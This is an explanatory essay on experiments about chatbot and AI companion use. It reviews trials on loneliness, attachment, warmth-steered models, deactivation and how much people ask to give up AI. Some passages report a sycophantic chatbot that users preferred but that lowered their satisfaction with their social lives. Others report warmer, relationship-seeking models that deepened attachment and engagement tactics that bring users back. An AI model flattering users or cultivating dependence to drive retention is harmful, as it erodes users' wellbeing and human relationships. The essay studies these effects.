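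Many companies aim for retention. Aubakirova recommends it to AI founders as a "North Star Metric", the figure that guides a company's decisions. OpenAI has said it cares more about return visits than time spent. This protects users against tricks that prolong a conversation, like "one more thing", but not against evening messages that bring them back.

OpenAI says it doesn't pursue return visits alone. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) states OpenAI's aim as building AI that "maximizes user benefit while minimizing potential harms", including overreliance, and says that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance partly support its claim, since a model that kept people coming back by acting needy should score badly on them. The tests would not detect a reminder or a subscription plan that had the same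 effect.

Companies can also reply that tricks such as reminders don't hold people for long. Any app can send them, yet almost four in five annual subscribers to AI apps don't renew. A growth consultant quoted by RevenueCat says many of these apps get little long-term use because people came for one feature they had seen in a trending video. A product that keeps people for years in such a market probably gives them something they want.

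This is a good argument about the average subscriber, who can evidently leave without much trouble, but it is weaker for the roughly 6% still paying monthly after a year. A reminder that fails with nearly everyone could still work on the few people who find a companion hardest to resist, and they would make up a growing share of the remaining users.

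## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot can separate what the chatbot does to people from what kind of people keep using it, which companies' records cannot do. If a lottery decides who talks to a chatbot for a month, the users and non-users start out alike on average, so a clear difference between them at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

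In the quadratic model, a month of assigned conversations builds up a habit stock that the person did not choose. Her wellbeing afterwards, at times when she isn't chatting, gives an estimate of φ, the effect of past use on the rest of her life. Whether she keeps chatting after the assignment ends is a clue to ζ, the amount by which past use makes further use more rewarding. But researchers usually pay people to take part, so they rarely learn who would have come back unpaid.

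### Relief within a single session

The evidence that companions help is strongest over a few minutes of use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after a single session. Each participant talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. It also helped more than people had expected.

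Asking people the same question twice can lead them to report an improvement, so the team ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards, and they still found the effect. They also compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

In a further study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over seven days. But according to a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), the benefit did not build up from one session to the next.

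This pattern can explain long retention without dependence. A user who is lonely every evening and gets an hour's relief has a good reason to come back every evening. If experienced wellbeing is the standard, those hours are a benefit even if she wakes up as lonely as before. In the model, her ξ (the chatbot's immediate appeal) is high and her φ is near zero.

### Two or three weeks of daily use

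Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another randomly chosen first-year student, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Li's team had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as an ideal friend might.

The University of British Columbia's own summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Those who texted Sam did no better than those who kept a journal. They did report less negative mood after a chat than the journal group did after writing, and Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after they talk to an AI. So the trial doesn't contradict the one-session experiments,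 because it measured a longer-lasting effect.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students expressed much less towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. Another explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details when the study ended, while very few in the chatbot group kept chatting with Sam.

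The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because they had met the students briefly in person before texting them. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, but this limited the human partners as much as the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing New York Times word games. At the end, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers friendships, family ties and belonging. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group, so the trial would probably have missed a small effect in either direction.

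Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to seek out people, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't give.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a strong correlation, about 0.7 by the third week), but they did not score any better on social health. Their impression may have been right about something the scale did not detect. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution with testimonials from devoted users, who are likely to see their companions as humanlike.

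Guingrich and Graziano measure habit formation by unpaid use after the trial, and by that measure the games were more habit-forming than Replika. Four weeks later, 26 people were still playing the games, while six were still using Replika. Most people would probably assume that the 26 kept playing because they liked crosswords, not because they had become dependent. That is the favourable reading of retention, and the follow-up gives no more reason to reject it for the six Replika users than for the 26 players.

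### A month with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials between April and June 2025, and varied how much the chatbot's replies encouraged a personal relationship with the user. They took Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download, and added a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a chosen trait. Their vector made replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, claims of feelings and experiences, personal disclosures and signs of caring about the user. They multiplied the vector by five values from −1 to +1 to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Written instructions can produce a similar range, but in tests a simulated user could get a model to stop following them partway through a conversation, while the steered model kept its style.

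In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version of the model each person got, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

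The table compares people assigned to either warm version with people assigned to either cold one. Scores run from 0 to 100, except the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, whole month | No clear difference |
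| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank about equally because people slowly tired of them and because people came to enjoy the cold versions more. The cold versions were closer to the good music in Stigler and Becker's example, which people enjoy more with practice. The warm versions also improved people's mood about 2.5 points more during emotional conversations, but this advantage faded too.

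Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people each week whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. This distress rose over the month for every version of the chatbot, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. People's ratings of how understood they felt fell by an average of 1.7 points a week.

The moderately warm version (+0.5) was the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. The warmest version put some people off. A company that tried several levels of warmth and kept the most engaging would therefore end up near the level that makes users most attached. The team estimated that a typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about +0.3.

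The experiment found no detectable effect on health, and the estimate is precise. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so the warm versions neither helped nor hurt the average participant by much. But the experiment compares warm chatbots with cold ones, and everyone in it had been talking to a chatbot for a month, so it provides little evidence about the effect of having a chatbot at all.

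### Wanting more while liking less

In theory, a person's wanting can grow while their liking fades. To test this, Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each person. The first tracked liking, measured by how engaging and likeable the person found the model after each conversation. The second tracked wanting, measured by weekly separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

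| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The largest group, 45.2%, came to like the model more and miss it more, as people do with a new friend or hobby. Another 18.1% came to like it less and miss it less. A further 13.8% liked it more without missing it more, which Kirk and colleagues call healthy satiation. The other 23.0% missed it more while liking it less, which they see as an early sign of dependency.

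They express the effect of warmth on this last group as a number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

One more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed it, against about 21% with a cold one. The difference between emotional topics and politics was also one person in every 23. The combination closest to what a companion app offers was a warm version with emotional topics. One more person in every 11 showed the pattern with both of these than with neither, which implies about 27% against 18%.

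"Harm" here means being in the table's top right-hand cell, not that anyone's health got worse. Several features of the trial make that cell a doubtful measure of dependence.

One is chance. Sorting people by the direction of a line, however slight its slope, puts even people whose feelings didn't change into one of the four cells, and random ups and downs determine which one. The wanting line is based on only four weekly ratings, and most of the average rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Someone who rated her sadness at 40 for three weeks and 48 in the last would have a line rising by 2.4 points a week, which is steeper than the average.

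Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have ended up wanting more while liking less. The actual figure was 23.0%, so wanting and liking tended to move together in this trial, and the size of this group is no evidence that the trial found a distinct type of person.

The comparison between warm and cold models is more reliable, because chance errors should be about equally common with both and would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. Even so, ratings of the warm models started higher and had more room to fall. Suppose one person's rating of a warm model drops from 70 to 67 while another's rating of a cold model rises from 59 to 63, changes close to the averages in the trial. The first person counts as liking the model less, even though she still enjoys it more than the second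 person does.

Sadness at an ending is also closer to attachment than to the compulsive urge that Robinson and Berridge describe. Attachment can grow quickly without dependence. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use an assistant such as ChatGPT for social and emotional purposes for ten minutes a day, and compared them with 60 who carried on as usual. After five weeks, agreement with the statement "I feel attached" had risen by 33 percentage points among the active users. As Guingrich and Graziano note, dependence did not rise significantly, and the active users came to enjoy time with other people more. One of the suggested activities was trying to build a friendship with the AI, which makes the attachment less surprising.

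### What paid attendance hides

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session. This retention rate is far higher than that of almost any consumer app. It was no different for the warm and cold versions, although one made people noticeably more attached. The payments explain why people came back, so the trial cannot show whether those who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less would, without payment, have used it more than they would have chosen in advance.

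At the end, the team said that the servers would shut down and offered participants the chance to say goodbye to the model. The wage was fixed, so anyone who did so was using unpaid time. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9), which supports the questionnaire as a measure of attachment. However, people who had the coldest version also said goodbye quite often, and nearly 16% of them came away feeling worse about the model, so politeness or curiosity must account for some of the goodbyes.

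People who had talked to the model for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once. They also reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship. Habit formation would produce this pattern, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The month-long group also answered the questions about intentions right after their last conversation, while the others answered about a month after their only one, so part of the gap in intentions could be an effect that would have faded within weeks.

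Comparing chatbot versions within each study avoids bias from differences in who joined. Warmth raised intentions to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points after a month but made no clear difference after a single conversation. This is reasonable evidence that repeated contact with a warm chatbot creates some demand for more, which means a positive ζ in the quadratic model. The evidence is equally consistent with a rational habit and a harmful one.

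People who discussed politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 SD) than people who had talked to the model once, while people who discussed their feelings were no different from the single-conversation group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something more useful. Within the month-long trial, which did assign topics at random, emotional conversations left people 0.06 SD worse off than political ones. That difference is tiny, but it conflicts with the idea that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings every day brings lasting relief.

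### Assigned conditions and chosen use

The four-week trial that ran alongside OpenAI's study of its heaviest users comes closer to observing voluntary use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

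In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of the four outcomes. Neither an engaging voice nor a month of personal topics made people measurably lonelier or more dependent. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

These results differ in how well they show what the chatbot caused. The voice and the topic were randomly assigned, so a difference between those groups would have been an effect of the chatbot. According to Guingrich and Graziano's description of the trial, participants were told to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could choose whether to continue beyond that. Someone going through a bad month had more reason to keep talking and was also likely to score worse at the end, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Becker and Murphy made the same point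 about unhappy addicts. But the extra minutes could also have displaced time with friends.

The correlations were also small. Guingrich and Graziano put them between 0.03 and −0.06 on the scale the researchers used. They add that loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month across all conditions, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or filling in surveys could have caused the declines. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

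Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it socially. This is a correlation too, but it is relevant to retention because these people are presumably among the most likely to keep using it.

### How other people seem afterwards

A chatbot could change a user's relationships without changing her mood or loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by comparing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with one that took no side. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions, then predicted how discussing it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need 0.18 SD more effort to make themselves understood. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

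That effect came after a single conversation. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas. Those with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference of 0.20 SD means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

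The analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot made users feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for the sycophantic version. This is the best experimental evidence so far for a negative φ, and it resembles the case of the woman who finds being with friends harder after a year with a companion. But the evidence is modest, because the satisfaction measure was exploratory and Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen dilemmas in which the user was doing something questionable, where flattery could do the most damage.

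In the last experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users choose would therefore tend to supply the version that lowered satisfaction with other people. This is a direct example of people preferring something that later reduces their welfare, though they chose after a few minutes and the loss was small.

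In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, yet users' social health did not suffer after a month. Users' sense of being understood grew slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial but declined in Kirk and colleagues'. The two trials used different models and different questions, one asked after every conversation and the other once a week, and neither trial shows which pattern is typical.

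### Why the results differ

The longer trials look less contradictory when set beside what each compared the chatbot with.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness or wellbeing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal | No difference |
| Li | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student | Chatbot did less for loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference |
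| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social life, same mood |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder chatbot | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No difference |
| Student trial described by De Freitas | 6 weeks | No app | Better wellbeing, less loneliness |

The only lasting benefit comes from a trial of a wellness-oriented companion, which also made students feel more connected to their university. This is evidence that a chatbot built for the purpose can have a positive φ. But the comparison group was given nothing to do, and people who take up any new daily activity may feel better for a while, or expect to. When the comparison group keeps a journal or plays word games, which controls for these effects, the benefit disappears. The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. For someone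 who would lie awake doing nothing, a comparison with no app is fairer.

The comparison with human company also depends on the length of the study. In one session, an AI companion relieved loneliness as well as a stranger did. Over two weeks, the stranger helped more, perhaps because people who text every day get to know each other. Conversations with a person can build a lasting connection, but the trials give little evidence that conversations with a general-purpose chatbot do.

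Differences between users matter less than one might expect. Guingrich and Graziano found no larger social impact, for better or worse, among participants who were lonelier and had more mental health problems and lower self-esteem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with weaker social networks were affected no more than others. But few participants in any of these studies are likely to have been severely isolated. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC that companions might be valuable for people such as isolated older adults, who have fewer chances to meet others, and no result in the table rules that out.

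### New users and people who stay for years

These trials estimate the average effect on recruits, most of whom wouldn't have kept using the chatbot on their own. Long-term users are a minority, like the 9% who were still using Replika at Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up. If a companion improved the wellbeing of that 9% by half a standard deviation (SD), a large effect, and did nothing for everyone else, the average effect would be less than 0.05 SD. That would be easy to miss even in a trial as large as Kirk and colleagues', and an equally large harm to the same people would be just as hard to detect. A null result for new users is therefore compatible with a large benefit or a large harm among those who stay.

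A month may also be too short for the habit stock to build up, depending on ρ, the share of the stock that carries over. At the rate Allcott and colleagues estimated for phone apps, a new user reaches 70% of her long-run stock in three weeks, so a month would reveal most of the long-run effect. Friendships fade more slowly. If 90% of the stock carries over from month to month, one month of use produces only a tenth of the eventual effect, and a long-run loss of 0.5 SD would show up as 0.05 SD.

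The chatbots in the trials also differed from long-term companions. Llama and GPT-4o played characters that the researchers had written, in sessions of fixed frequency, and Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation. No participant had spent two years building a character, and Sam did not send unprompted messages saying that it missed them. Guingrich and Graziano's participants did use the real Replika app, but they hadn't sought it out. They received $110 and had to submit a daily screenshot. Someone who chooses to download a companion, for example after a divorce, may get more from it than they did.

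Stopping was also easy for them. Whether people keep using a chatbot unpaid after three weeks shows whether they have formed a habit at all, and most hadn't. It shows little about how hard it is to give up a companion after three years, or whether life is better afterwards. Researchers can hardly assign someone a three-year habit, so to study one they have to find long-term users and take the chatbot away.

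## Experiments that take the chatbot away or pay people to use less

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users of a product to stop using it. It therefore measures the product's effect on people who had kept using it, who are the people counted in retention figures.

Taking the chatbot away doesn't show how those people's lives would have gone if they had never started, because some effects of past use outlast the product. The shy man in the earlier example kept what he had learned, so a researcher who took his chatbot away for a week would conclude that it did nothing for him, even though all of his gains came from it. For the woman who had grown apart from her friends, whose utility fell from 1 to −1, the same researcher would value the chatbot at 2 a week, twice what she had gained by starting. A short removal therefore mainly shows a product's day-to-day benefit or harm.

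### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran such an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had held an account for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The team randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

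The control group took the one-day break. People who give up a product for a study may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect them to. Having both groups stop for at least a day gives both some reason to think this, which makes the comparison fairer.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those from other devices. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the study would have learned of this only if participants admitted it. Among people who answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully.

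The table compares the two groups' changes from where they started, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | 14-day group minus one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after access returned | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not quite significant) |
| Time spent working | No clear difference |
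| Emotional state and wider wellbeing | No clear difference |

The fall in loneliness is small. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the 14-day group would have ended up less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time.

In short daily surveys, the 14-day group reported interacting with more people each day, and their lead grew over the two weeks. Their lead in time spent socializing also grew, but its average over the period was not statistically significant. People may need time to get back into the habit of asking each other things.

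When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change and a similar share described an improvement. About 19% had sought out more contact, and 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. Nearly 8% said they had turned to people instead of an AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe or brainstorming with a colleague.

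An exploratory analysis also linked time spent socializing after one week, and satisfaction with it, to less loneliness at the end of the study. This supports the idea that contact with people explains the result. But the experiment didn't randomly assign socializing, so people who were already becoming less lonely may have socialized more.

Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and its estimate of −0.16 is too uncertain to distinguish from −0.10, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew after people got ChatGPT back. It does suggest that the improvement didn't vanish immediately. At follow-up, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been clear at the end of the two weeks.

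### Longer tenure and a larger fall in loneliness

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the fall in loneliness depended on how people had used AI before. The time they spent on it each day made no difference (0.002, p = 0.965), but loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021). If that coefficient is for one standard deviation of account age, as is usual, loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD for people with accounts of average age, by about 0.21 SD for those one standard deviation above the average, and not at all for those one standard deviation below it.

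Losing access to ChatGPT reduced loneliness most among the longest-standing users. This experimental result bears more directly on retention than any other, because a retention curve tracks how long people stay. If people stay because a product improves their lives, losing it should hurt the longest-standing users most. These users' long tenure was clearly not a sign that ChatGPT had made them less lonely, though they may still have been right to stay, because its usefulness at work could have outweighed the loneliness.

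Researchers can't randomly assign how long ago people opened their accounts, so the tenure result has more than one possible explanation. For example, early adopters may be more likely to work alone at a computer, and might benefit more from a break however long they had used ChatGPT. The team balanced tenure between the two groups, which makes the comparison fair among people of similar tenure but doesn't explain why the effect differs between long-term and newer users.

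Long use may make ChatGPT more isolating, or the people it isolates may be more likely to stay. Either way, the users who remain are the ones who became less lonely without it. The cause therefore matters less for interpreting a retention curve than for a new user deciding whether to continue. She should expect the effect on her to grow only if long use itself produces it.

The difference between tenure and daily time is less certain than the two p-values suggest. The coefficients differ by about 0.11, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.07. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that tenure matters, but it can't show that tenure matters more than daily time. People also reported both figures themselves, and they probably remember when they opened an account better than they can estimate their daily minutes.

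### How firm the result is

Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more precise than that plan implies, but the p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. It is also probably smaller than 0.10, because when a study can only just detect an effect, the results that reach significance tend to be those that chance has exaggerated.

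Dropouts are a bigger worry. In the 14-day group, 85.9% answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, but only 74.3% of the one-day control group did, perhaps because its members stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the extra people who left the control group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make that group look lonelier than it really was, and deactivation would seem more helpful than it was.

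For this to explain the whole effect, those people would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD more than the controls who stayed, which is hard to believe. But a gap of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the surveys recorded.

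OpenAI paid the participants through a research grant but had no part in the design or analysis. The main finding is unwelcome to the company, so the funding is no particular reason to doubt it.

### Displacement without compulsion

Of these people, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the group's conversations. If ChatGPT left them lonelier, it did so by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague. This kind of displacement can happen without any attachment to the chatbot.

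The result doesn't require dependence either. A user might decide, on reflection, that finishing work an hour earlier is worth asking her colleagues fewer questions. To show dependence, the experiment would have had to find that people were using AI more than they would choose to. Most of those who finished the trial went two weeks without AI when paid $80, which is evidence against severe compulsion among people willing to try.

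People's use once they were free to return is a better test, because by then they had experienced life without the assistant. The 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI afterwards than the one-day group (by 0.43 SD). If they did cut back, they may have decided that they had been using it too much, or the break may have weakened a habit. The ChatGPT records that 326 people shared don't show clearly whether the 14-day group cut back at all. Both time and messages suggested less use, but the standard error for time was about four times the estimate.

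In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work for four days without language models. The participants had come to feel that they burdened other people by asking for help. One worried about being called a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks what they could easily look up. When the break forced them to ask anyway, some found people more helpful than the chatbot. One thought colleagues would talk to each other much more if the break lasted a year.

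The ten users also found the break uncomfortable, put off tasks and misjudged how long their work would take. All of them said language models had held back their skills, like the translator in the earlier example. The four-day break was too short to rebuild a skill. But several participants felt the work was more their own and that they understood it better.

Oh and colleagues had no comparison group and had screened people for dependence on these tools, so their study can't show how common any of this is. It does illustrate a problem with every voluntary removal, which is that people volunteer to give something up when they can most easily do without it. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

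These findings are not a reliable guide to companion apps, because people who stop using one lose companionship as well as a source of information. Stopping could benefit them more than it did ChatGPT users if the app had displaced time with friends, but it could leave them lonelier if they have nobody else to talk to.

### Paying people to use less and letting them set limits

Taking a product away shows how people fare without it but not whether they were using more than they wanted. Allcott and colleagues designed their smartphone experiment to test for such overuse and to separate it from ordinary habit. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app on each person's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

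A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus for cutting back over three weeks. The bonus was $50 for each hour they took off their daily average, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. They learned about the bonus three weeks before that period began. Separately, a random 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on any app. A new or changed limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately.

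| Part of the experiment | Change in use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| While the bonus ran | 56 fewer minutes a day | How much people value the time |
| Three weeks after it ended | 19 fewer minutes a day | Habit |
| The next three weeks | 12 fewer minutes a day | How quickly the habit fades |
| Between the announcement and the start | 5 fewer minutes a day | Planning for the habit |
| Self-set limits, over twelve weeks | 22 fewer minutes a day | Self-control problems |

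People who had received the bonus still used the apps less after it ended, when an hour on Instagram no longer cost them any money. Price can't explain the remaining reduction, so it is evidence of habit. The limits changed no price and offered no payment, so a person who was content with her use had no reason to set one. Of those who had the tool, 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

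People cut back by 5 minutes a day before the bonus began, which looks a little like planning for the habit. But most of that reduction came soon after the announcement, whereas planning would have produced more of it close to the start. Allcott and colleagues therefore left out the first half of the period. In the second half, people cut back by about 2 minutes a day, or 12% of the 16 minutes that full foresight implies, although they forecast quite accurately how long the bonus would keep affecting them.

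Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by half that amount, 24 minutes a day, in their first three weeks. The estimate is larger because, in the model, an extra minute today also strengthens the habit and so adds to later use.

The larger figure has weaker support. If habit magnified the effect in this way, the limits should have cut use more over time as old habits faded. Instead, their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to keep to the limits may have worn off. It is safer to say that the limits cut use by about a sixth, and that the long-run share of use due to self-control problems may be higher.

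The average also hides wide differences. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If companion users vary as much, we will learn little about the few who struggle from a typical user's experience.

### A small loss beside a large benefit

In the same brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. The calculation is short. People overused the apps by about 0.4 hours a day. The last minute of that was worth $1.09 an hour less to them than the alternative, while the first was worth about the same as the alternative, so the average loss was half of $1.09:

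0.405 hours × $1.09 × ½ = $0.22 a day

Over 21 days this comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep their limits. Across 254 million American social media users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. The brief cites estimates that a single social media platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. By these estimates, people would be better off using somewhat less social media but worse off using none.

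The estimate leaves out φ, the effect of past use on the rest of a person's life. Someone who has neglected her friends for three years may have lost far more than 22 cents a day. The comparison with total value has the same gap, because people who say how much they want to keep a product may not count damage they haven't noticed.

Social media looks worse in studies that measured wellbeing directly. According to the brief, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 SD on a wellbeing index, and a longer experiment that removed either Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved wellbeing by about 0.05 SD. In the smartphone experiment, the bonus also raised wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The limits, which cut use by much less, raised it by 0.04 SD, too little to distinguish from no effect.

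The ChatGPT trial found no change in wellbeing, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that ChatGPT is less harmful than Facebook. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group scored 0.065 SD higher on wider wellbeing than the one-day group, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.06 to +0.19. An effect as large as Facebook's falls well within that interval.

### What people demand for giving up AI

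Economists often value free products by asking how much money people would accept to go without them. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) proposed doing this on a large scale for digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, "starting tomorrow morning", for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum.

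Half would have accepted about $11, up from $3.40 in July 2025. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, even with valuations capped at $500. Regular users' median was about $37 higher than infrequent users', and 12% of those offered $500 refused it. With 115 million users, the mean implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an update from the same project, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average valuation had fallen slightly.

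The low median means that most users are probably not dependent, since someone who used AI compulsively would be unlikely to give it up for a month for the price of a lunch. The minority who refuse $500 could be dependent or could be benefiting from AI. A programmer who earns her living with an assistant would refuse, and so might someone who can't face an evening without her AI companion.

User B from the earlier example shows how much the sum a user asks for can differ from the benefit she gets. Her utility had settled at −150 a month. Suppose a researcher offers her money to stop using the companion for one month, starting tomorrow. The temptation she feels in the evenings doesn't affect her decision, because the choice is about the future. She compares −150 with the −600 she would have in a month without the companion, and asks for the difference of 450.

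| | User B |
|---|---|
| Payment she demands for a month without the companion | 450 |
| True cost of that month, counting its effect on later months | 105 |
| Monthly gain from the companion, compared with never having started | −150 |

She asks for more money than she would if she considered that her habit would be weaker for a while after the month off. She demands a substantial payment to give up something that has made her life worse, because the payment measures what she would lose now, given the habit she already has. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and lost expertise.

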